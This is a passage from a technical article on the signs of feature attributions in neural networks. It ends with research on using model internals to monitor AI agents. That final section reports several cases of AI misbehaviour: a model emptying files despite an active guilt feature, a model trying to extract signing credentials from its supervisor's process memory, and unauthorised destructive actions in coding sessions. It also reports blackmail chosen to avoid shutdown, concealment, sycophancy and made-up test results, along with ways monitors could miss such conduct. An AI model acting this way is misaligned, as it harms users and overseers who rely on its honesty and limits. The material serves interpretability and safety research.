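| $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | +1 | +3 and −3 | 4 − 3 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, and raising either number never lowers the minimum. Yet in each network, CAFE gives one of the numbers a negative contribution, and the combined scores are 0 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 0 in the second. Dejl and colleagues accept that CAFE can treat equivalent networks differently. They want it to find features whose contributions oppose each other inside the network, even if this isn't visible in the output.

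That aim is reasonable for studying a network's mechanism, but a gross amount then describes the mechanism and may not correspond to any possible change in the output. In one of the paper's own examples, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$ outputs 0 for every x, yet at x = 1 CAFE gives +1 to x and −1 to the constant.

Large gross amounts aren't always artefacts, however. Another of their examples is a neuron with weights of 50 and −51 and a smooth cut-off. When both inputs go from 1 to 2, the output changes by only 0.11, but CAFE gives contributions of about 49 on each side. If only the first input had changed, the output would have risen by 49.16, so the large contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing that input alone. One extra run with only one input changed is enough to tell such a case from an artefact.

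One can also define gross amounts from the outputs alone. The Shapley value is an average of a feature's effects in different contexts, and nothing prevents a researcher from averaging the positive and negative effects separately:

$$\phi_i^+ = \sum_S w_S \max\big(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S),\,0\big), \qquad \phi_i^- = \sum_S w_S \min\big(f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S),\,0\big)$$

As before, $w_S$ is the weight of the group S in the Shapley formula. For the minimum, each number gets +½ and no negative part, however the model computes it. For exclusive-or with both features on, each feature gets +½ and −½ instead of a net 0. A feature has two non-zero parts only if its effect changes direction among these contexts.

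This version also solves part of the problem with scales. In the earlier two-feature model, the first feature's Shapley value was +0.5 in log-odds and −0.065 in probability. Its gross parts are +1.5 and −1 in log-odds, and about +0.13 and −0.19 in probability. Moving from one scale to another that increases with it changes the size of each effect but not its direction, so each part keeps its sign. The baseline and the equal weighting of orders are still conventions, and the calculation takes as many model runs as the ordinary Shapley value.

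### Scores for interactions

Instead of dividing a joint effect among features, a researcher can report it as a separate item. For two features, with $f_{ab}$ for the output when both are present, $f_a$ and $f_b$ when only one is, and $f_0$ for the baseline output, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = f_{ab} - f_a - f_b + f_0$$

This is the same departure from additivity that epidemiologists calculate from risks. In the heart attack neuron, a contributes 0.9 alone, b contributes 0 alone, and the interaction is 0 − 0.9 − 0 + 0 = −0.9. The three numbers add up to the output of 0, and the negative interaction shows that b blocks a's effect. The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each feature.

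A negative interaction can mean that one feature blocks another or that the two duplicate each other's effect. If either of two features is enough for an output of 1, each has a separate effect of 1 and their interaction is −1, although neither opposes the output. The separate effects distinguish the two cases, since b has no effect alone in the heart attack neuron and so can't be duplicating another feature's effect. But recoding a feature or changing the scale can still reverse an interaction's sign, as in epidemiology.

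Once the baseline and scale are fixed, the full set of scores is unique, because each score is the part of a group's effect that the scores of its smaller subgroups don't explain. But the number of scores roughly doubles with each added feature. For thirty features, stopping at pairs leaves 465 scores, which take 466 runs of the model. If an effect appears only when three features are present together, though, every single and pairwise score is 0 and the whole effect is missing. A method that stops at pairs but must satisfy completeness has to divide that effect among the three pairs, so contributions for and against can again cancel within a pair's score.

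### Sets of features that suffice

The other alternative identifies sufficient sets of features instead of reporting amounts. For a yes-or-no question about the output, a set is sufficient if its features' actual values guarantee the answer whatever values the other features take. The useful sets are the minimal ones, as with sufficient causes of disease.

Suppose we ask whether the heart attack neuron outputs 0, and each feature is either present or absent. For the patient with both features, the presence of b suffices, because the output is then 0 whether or not a is present. Feature a is in no minimal sufficient set. For a patient with a but not b, the output is positive, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of two facts, that a is present and that b is absent.

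These minimal sets also distinguish cases that the Shapley value does not. When two features are both on, the Shapley value gives each +½, whether the network needs both features or either one is enough. A network that needs both has one minimal set containing both features, while a network that needs either one has two minimal sets of one feature each.

A list of sufficient sets does not directly give the evidence against an output. Suppose the output is positive when 2a − b is above zero, and both features are present. Then a alone suffices, and b does not appear in the list because it lowers the total too little to change the output. Finding the features that work against an output would require measuring the margin by which the output holds, which again involves amounts and a scale.

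The lists can also be long. If the output is positive when at least 11 of 21 features are present, and all 21 are present, then any 11 of them form a minimal set, which gives 352,716 sets. Someone who reports only one set is choosing which features to leave out, even though those features are no less important. Even the complete list may not reveal the mechanism, since different sets of sufficient causes can produce the same outcomes.

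Checking a single set also takes a lot of computation. With thirty on/off features, a set of five suffices only if the answer is the same for all 33.5 million combinations of the other 25. Formal verification can sometimes avoid trying them all, but no efficient method is known for networks in general. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula, and the empty set suffices for "true" only if the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem in computer science to check. Random sampling takes much less computation, but as with monotonicity, finding no exceptions in a sample does not prove that there are none.

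## How do signs behave inside language models?

The heart attack neuron outputs 0 when its two inputs cancel, so its output doesn't show that it received any input. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of their features are inactive on any given prompt, some because nothing activates them and others because another feature suppresses them.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. At each token, every layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token separately.

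### How an attribution graph gets its signs

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they train to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using more interpretable features. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token. An edge in the graph runs from an active feature s to a later target t, which is another active feature or an output logit. The edge's value is

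$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct connections from s to t. Activations are never negative, so the edge takes its sign from $w_{s\to t}$. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If they are +5, +1 and −2, the input is 4. The feature's activation is then also 4, provided that this is above its threshold. Below the threshold, the activation is 0.

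These sums are exact because the graph holds everything nonlinear between two features fixed. The attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier token) and the divisors that normalize the residual stream keep their values from the original prompt. Fixed "error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, so the accounting and removal readings agree for a single edge.

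In the real model, removing a feature can change the attention patterns and switch other features on or off. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the two responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The sign of a short step is therefore more trustworthy than the sign of a long path, even when multiplying the signs along the path gives a definite answer.

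### A suppressed feature reads zero

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions and declines others. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a sports figure of that name. Features for sports push it towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that fire in any conversation with a user excite them. Features for unfamiliar names excite them further.

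If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features then weaken or turn off, and no longer block the answer.

In an invented example, a "can't answer" feature has a default input of +4 and a threshold of 0, and each unit of its activation lowers the answer's logit by 1. For Batkin, its activation is 4 and its edge to the logit is −4. For Jordan, the known-entity features add −6, so the input is −2 and the activation is 0. The edge to the logit is then also 0, and the graph leaves the feature out. Without the known-entity features, the activation would be 4 and the logit would fall by 4. On the removal reading, the known-entity features therefore support the answer by 4, but the graph of the answer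 contains no path that shows this.

Lindsey and colleagues found the suppression because they already suspected it. They traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, then tested the result with interventions. Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words like "Underspecified". But switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

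The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The negative edges from these features to "can't answer" accurately describe what happened in the model, but the features were active even though the model did not know the answer.

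### Finding features that could have been active

A researcher who suspects that a particular silent feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but without such a guess there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, such as a known and an unknown name, and keeping every feature that is active in at least one of them. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they enter the analysis of Jordan as well. This works only if the researcher correctly guesses which difference matters. If both prompts named famous athletes, for example, most of those features would be silent in both.

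They also suggest looking for silent features that would become active if just one other feature were removed. Studying the connections between features across all prompts doesn't solve the problem, because many of those connections are accidental and have to be filtered out. An obvious filter, which keeps only connections between features that are often active together, would also delete the connection between a feature and one it reliably suppresses, because those two are rarely active at the same time.

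In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) proposed looking for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature of an image classifier at once. They add up the positive and negative attributions to the feature's input separately, and choose images for which both totals are large. One such image for a curve detector contains a curve that excites it in one place and a curve that inhibits it in another. On these images, the feature would fire wrongly without its negative inputs. However, a network that stores more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap. An unrelated feature can then excite the detector by accident, while a negative weight cancels that excitation. Both totals can therefore be large even on an image that contains nothing relevant to the detector.

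### When an intervention changes which features are active

An inactive feature can also become active during an experiment. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied sparse autoencoders that score every feature, keep a fixed number of the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention at an earlier layer then lowers the second score from 3 to 2.8. A standard graph, which keeps the original selection, predicts that the second feature falls to 2.8 and the third stays at 0. But the autoencoder now keeps the third feature instead of the second, so the second falls to 0 and the third rises to 2.9.

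Li tested five public pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia language models with 70 or 160 million parameters. Each pair covers one layer and the next. Zeroing one feature changed the selection of features at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change. Reducing a feature by 10 per cent changed the selection in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

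To address this, Li adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including the silent ones, and then selects again. On the main pair, this cut the median error for a zeroed feature from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

However, selecting features again made predictions of the model's output worse. Li inserted each graph's predicted features into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits with the new selection and 0.146 with the old one. The new selection also did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation changes sharply, even if the activation barely changes. The part of the activation that the autoencoder does not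 reproduce also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed. The error nodes in Anthropic's graphs are fixed in a similar way.

The output test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders. The type of autoencoder also matters. In one that keeps every positive score, features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping, and the standard graph's median error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders do have thresholds at which features jump, but Li did not test them. Li recommends rerunning the model to find the effect of a particular intervention. On a graphics processor, this took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the improved graph.

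### Attention scores depend on pairs of features

Holding attention patterns fixed can remove the most important step from a graph. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows a strong positive edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, and "Aunt" gets no credit for directing attention there.

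Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the features at the current token, called the query, and at the earlier token, called the key. Apart from terms for biases and reconstruction errors, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}$$

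Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature i at the query, $b_j$ is the activation of feature j at the key, and $m_{ij}$ is the head's weight for that pair. One more unit of query feature i changes the score by $\sum_j b_j m_{ij}$. Each pair's weight has a fixed sign, but this sum can be positive for one key and negative for another, so the effect of a single feature on the score has no fixed sign.

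The researchers found an example in questions about whether a banana is yellow or red. Heads they call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, leading the model to answer "Yes". Discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit, leading to "No". The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse, so the "banana" feature has a crossover in each group. If a concordance head's weights were +2 for yellow and −2 for red, averaging them would give "banana" an effect of zero, as the Shapley value does for exclusive-or.

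To test this account, they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. This was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23 by responding to numbers five apart.

Even the sign of a pair does not determine how attention will change, because the head applies a softmax to its scores and, as with logits, only the differences between scores matter. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative contributions at every token, but they still have to search by hand for the important ones.

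### Refusal features in multiple-choice questions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) shows a negative pair changing a model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. Adding a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer reduced its accuracy to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give.

The model still seemed to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. In 93 per cent of cases, a "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option. Normally, this feature forms a positive pair with a feature for having to answer a multiple-choice question, and the pair draws attention to the right option. With the harmful statement, the attention heads often attended more to the wrong option.

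The researchers traced this to a feature that normally fires when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This refusal feature formed a negative pair with features that detect harm in the options, with a weight 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. It hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature, which one might have expected it to suppress. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

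The negative pair can change the answer only if it lowers the right option's score more than the wrong one's, because lowering both equally would leave their relative attention the same. In one experiment that fits this explanation, strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option, which should reduce attention there, raised accuracy to 81 per cent. But weakening the harm feature on the right option did not consistently help, possibly because the model uses many features to detect harm. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

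An ordinary attribution graph treats the disturbed attention pattern as fixed, so it would show only a weaker positive edge from the right option to the output. It would not show the refusal feature's effect on the attention pattern.

### Signs that vary from sample to sample

Many researchers look for a circuit, the part of a model that performs a whole task, by averaging attributions over many prompts. A circuit's edges are usually connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, checked how stable the signs of these averages are by scoring edges on each of ten samples of the data, using a form of attribution patching based on integrated gradients. In GPT-2, on a task that involved completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, 9.1 per cent of edges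 had a positive average in some samples and a negative one in others. In Qwen-2.5, on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5 per cent.

Most averages therefore kept their sign, but the edges may still have changed sign from prompt to prompt. Suppose an edge contributes +1 on 60 per cent of prompts and −1 on the rest. Its average is +0.2, and the standard error in a sample of 1,000 prompts is 0.03. The sample average would almost never be negative, even though the edge opposes the output on 40 per cent of prompts.

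Nikankin and colleagues then used the signs to choose circuits for six combinations of model and task. One quality measure scores how well a circuit performs the task, so it favours positive edges. On the validation data, dropping edges with unreliable signs improved this score in all six combinations, including a rise from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 on the names task. The other measure is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, including whatever works against the right answer. Dropping unreliable edges increased this distance in four of the six combinations, and for Qwen-2.5 on the names task it rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

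They also tried reserving part of the circuit for the strongest positive edges and choosing the rest by absolute size. This rule alone brought the circuit closer to the full model in three combinations and moved it further away in the other three. On the final test data, they combined each of the two sign rules with a better search algorithm. Each version beat the standard method in four of the six combinations, mostly by small margins. Knowing the sign thus helped most reliably in finding components that support the right answer.

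### Heads that write against the answer

Components that oppose the model's prediction are common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided the logit of the predicted token among individual MLP units and attention channels in 18 models. Contributions against the prediction added up to a median of seven times the net total. A typical model thus has about eight logits for the prediction and seven against it for every net logit.

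Much of what a layer adds to the residual stream follows a fixed pattern whatever the model is about to predict, and keeps the information there organised, so Oskin does not interpret this opposition as evidence for another answer. In one small model, eight components were enough to produce the same token after Oskin zeroed all the other units and channels at that position. Eight random components were not enough on any of 115 predictions. The test measures only which token ranks first, so the opposing components may still affect the model's confidence.

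Some opposing heads do have a known function. In the example with Mary and John, retrieval heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads in later layers then attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much this suppression reduces Mary's lead over John. The reduction was 1.1 logits, or about 25 per cent of the final lead, in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but only 0.2 logits, or about 5 per cent, in the 12-billion-parameter version.

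They suspect that suppression corrects an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, Mary's lead was larger in the middle layers than at the output, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. During training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of the overshoot, though this does not prove that one caused the other. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that some late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fire just before the word "Austin" but lower its logit, and they suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

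If so, the minus signs on these components are correct on the accounting reading but misleading on the evidence reading. A copy-suppression head lowers Mary's logit because the model already predicts Mary, not because the head has detected evidence for John.

Suppression can also help the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined heads in models of three sizes that attend to the second "John" in such sentences and lower John's logit. These heads get a plus sign if the output being explained is Mary's logit minus John's, and a minus sign if it is John's logit alone. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a head in Gemma 3-12B that suppresses the original answer after someone negates the question. Undoing part of that head's response raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129. In one example, the head suppressed "Red" and promoted words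 related to black, but the model's new answer was "Blue", so the head's minus sign for "Red" did not mean that it supported "Blue".

### Components that hide an ablation's effect

Opposing heads also make it harder to check signs by removing components. A copy-suppression head responds to the signal from the retrieval heads, so it suppresses less when they are gone. Other components may raise the answer's logit at the same time. Gupta and colleagues express the fall in Mary's lead after an ablation as

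$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution the removed heads had made, and R is the amount by which suppression weakens. B, the backup response, is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads weakened suppression by 0.32 logits, while the backup response added 0.51 and normalisation added about 0.14.

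To compare models of different sizes, they estimated the effect of removing heads that together contributed 0.5 logits directly to Mary's lead. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, removing the heads increased the lead by about 0.05 logits, so the accounting reading gave them a positive sign and the removal reading gave them a negative one. In the 12-billion-parameter model, removal reduced the lead by 0.38 logits, much closer to the direct contribution of 0.5.

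In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied backup heads in the smallest GPT-2. The right name originally had a lead of 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads that write it changed that lead by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing either group alone had little effect, but removing both did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

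Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the model is intact, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. They therefore remove the main heads first, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Their score uses the size of a head's effect, so it does not show whether the head supports or opposes the answer.

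Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on in response to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed the core's signal by degrees and measured the contribution of each later component r, which roughly followed a straight line:

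$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The core's signal λ (lambda) is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. The slope $\gamma_r$ (gamma) measures how a component responds to the core, and $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when λ is 0. The sign of this contribution can change with the core's signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, +0.5 without the core's signal and +2 when that signal is reversed.

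Of 81 components that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model but supported it by 3.9 after a strong enough intervention on the core. Setting the core's activation to zero, as many ablation studies do, sets λ to a value that differs from prompt to prompt, so the experimenter doesn't control how far the counterweights move or whether they change sign.

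The formula also allows for backups that look inactive. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is gone. It always responds to the core in the same way, but in the intact model that response cancels its own contribution. Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula mainly on true-or-false questions. In GPT-2's names circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed it, all as counterweights.

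Compensation may be a smaller problem in larger models. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the other attention heads compensated for about 80 per cent of the loss that remained after suppression had weakened, compared with about 9 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter model. Gupta and colleagues did not test anything larger, and many models now in use are much bigger.

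## Can a monitor read a model's reasons against an action from its internals?

A monitor is a system that reads a model's internals to flag or explain its behaviour. Many language models now work as agents that run code, change files and send messages, so the output to explain is often an action rather than a word. An investigator may want to know whether the model's internals represented any reason against a harmful action it took, or what caused a refusal.

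An investigator might call any of three findings about an active feature a "reason against" an action. The feature's content may be an objection, such as harm or guilt, its attribution to the action may be negative, or removing it and rerunning the model may make the action more likely. Content can differ from the other two even in a model that only adds up weighted features, because a feature that detects harm may have a positive or zero weight on the harmful action.

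Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, describes an internal objection whose effect is unknown. During training, an early version of the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. A bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it considered emptying the files instead. As it did, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The model emptied the files anyway, and the feature's activity alone doesn't show whether it made the model more likely to do so, less likely, or had no effect. Anthropic's analyses also indicated that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

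A feature can also suppress an action without representing an objection to it. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of being in an evaluation. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The inhibited thought, "this may be a test", is not an objection to helping with something harmful. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, and so would also protect real users.

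### An invented example

All three findings can conflict over a single feature. In this invented example, two features affect whether an agent deletes a shared database. "Harm recognised" is active when the model represents the damage the deletion would cause, and "user demands it" is active when the user insists.

| Features present | Log-odds of the action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 4.7% |
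| Harm recognised only | −5 | 0.7% |
| User demands it only | 2 | 88.1% |
| Both | 3 | 95.3% |

Suppose that both features are present and the baseline has neither. Recognising harm lowers the log-odds by 2 without the demand and raises them by 1 with it, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{harm}} = \frac{(-5+3) + (3-2)}{2} = -0.5$$

The feature represents an objection to the action and has a negative attribution, but removing it from the actual situation lowers the action's log-odds from 3 to 2. On the removal reading, then, the feature was supporting the action. This could happen if the model avoids causing harm when nobody is insisting but, under pressure, uses its representation of the damage to work out how to carry out the action.

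The sign of the attribution also depends on the scale and the baseline. In probabilities, the feature's Shapley value is +0.016, because the feature raises the probability of deletion from 88.1 to 95.3 per cent with the demand and lowers it by less, from 4.7 to 0.7 per cent, without it. In log-odds, the attribution is +1 if the baseline is a prompt with the same demand but no recognised harm. A developer who took the attribution of −0.5 as a reason to make the model recognise harm more often would make deletion more likely whenever users insist.

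### More or less of a feature, with the same result

Features in a real model also vary in strength, and a feature's effect can change direction as it gets stronger. Anthropic saw a feature's strength vary in a session in which Claude Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had signed before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process that supervised it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

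Anthropic tested the feature by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, or subtracts it. Both adding and subtracting the direction made the credential search rarer. On its own, the result of subtracting suggests that the feature had supported the search. With the direction subtracted, the model didn't consider searching the memory and tried to do the task by ordinary means, whereas with it added, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined.

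In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths, much as the drug's benefit rises up to a dose of 1 and then falls. Anthropic suggests that at low strength these features make the idea of the action more salient, while at high strength their negative connotation triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the overlap was small, with a cosine similarity of 0.13 for those three.

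Two different mechanisms had almost the same effect on how often the model searched for credentials. Anthropic could tell them apart because it also counted refusals.

### Calm before a destructive action

Frustration can have the same effect as a reason against deleting someone's files. Anthropic finds emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's activations, by comparing the activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. In the study that introduced these vectors, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences among 64 activities. The vectors' activations strongly predicted which activities the model preferred, and steering with a vector while the model read an option changed its preference for that option.

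For Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied destructive actions in its employees' coding sessions, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. These actions were hard to reverse, and the user had not adequately authorised them. The researchers cut each transcript just before the action and had an earlier version of the model continue from there many times while they steered it with different vectors.

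Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards the traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect. Even without steering, the positive emotion vectors were more active and the negative ones less active just before a destructive action than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. A monitor that watched only for signs of distress could therefore miss these destructive actions.

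Calm had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder describes a test in which the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that it would soon be shut down and found compromising information about the executive responsible. It chose blackmail in 22 per cent of cases. Strengthening a "despair" vector raised that rate, and strengthening a "calm" vector lowered it. The difference in models or in tasks could explain the contrast with Mythos Preview. Either way, a monitor can't treat calm as evidence for or against bad behaviour in general.

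Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may track situations the model represents rather than emotions. These situations, such as having few options left or having a clear path to a goal, may overlap with emotion vectors because people describe them in emotional words. If so, steering with the vectors works only where emotion and situation go together. In one of Peiris's examples, Mythos Preview had to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. On Peiris's account, these vectors followed the model's progress towards an answer it could hand in, whether or not the answer was correct.

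This account explains several results with one mechanism, but nobody has tested it against the alternative that the emotion representations themselves drive behaviour. Peiris proposes applying emotion vectors and sparse-autoencoder features to the same episodes. For two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, Anthropic reported features for concealment and strategic manipulation but did not report emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while those features were strongly active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of behaviour.

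### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

The steering experiments began with features or vectors that researchers already suspected, but attribution can search a much larger set. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically used a sparse autoencoder with two million features and looked for those that made a model give a bad answer rather than a good one. One of their models had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. They collected 35 prompts to which it gave both an aligned and a misaligned answer. They also collected 148 pairs of good and bad answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

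For feature i at token t of the prompt, their attribution to an answer is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-loss, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. Each pair's score is the attribution to the bad answer minus the attribution to the good one, both averaged over the prompt's tokens. The average score over all pairs estimates how much a feature raised the log-probability of the bad answers relative to the good ones. It doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves, since the model could give many other answers.

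The baseline is an average activation, so a feature that opposes the bad answer gets a positive attribution when it is less active than usual, as b did in the linear model with a baseline of 2. Someone who sees only the sign would think the feature favours the bad answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and described each one by the words whose directions were most similar to its own. The top 15 for the misaligned model included features described by "outrage", "hypocrisy", "alarm" and "immoral". According to the attributions, these were among the features that most favoured the misaligned answers, although their labels might be read as objections. The label "immoral" doesn't show whether a feature condemns bad behaviour or produces it.

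They then checked the features by steering. They subtracted each one from the misaligned model, added it to a separate aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many features changed behaviour in the predicted direction. Features selected by attribution did so more often, and had larger average effects, than features selected because their activations differed most between the two models.

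The same feature ranked first in both case studies. It is called the "provocative" feature because texts that activate it strongly include emotional political arguments, and steering with it makes the model write provocative and often violent rhetoric. Adding it to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53 per cent in one study and undesirable validation by 40 per cent in the other, more than any other feature tested. These figures measure the feature's effect in another model, not its contribution to the original answers, which the attributions estimate only by a linear approximation.

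The search targeted features that favour bad answers. Features at the other end of the same ranking would be candidate reasons against bad answers, and steering could test them in the same way. If removing one made bad answers more common, it would count as a reason against them by both attribution and removal, whatever its label.

### Explanations in words

Some recent monitors describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. One model writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

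The descriptions can mention guilt, rules or doubts without anyone choosing those concepts in advance. But training rewards a description for matching the activation, whether or not the concepts it mentions affect what the model does next. The method can therefore identify content in the activation, but separate attribution and removal tests are needed to check whether that content affects the model's behavior.

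The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the texts given to the model and found many invented details, such as the title of a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could not check claims about the model's beliefs in this way, because nobody can observe those beliefs.

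In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator based on Claude used this tool to look for places where the descriptions differed from what the model wrote. It read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In one coding session, the model wrote that a game strategy had won decisively in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at those tokens indicated that the model had never run the test and was making up the result.

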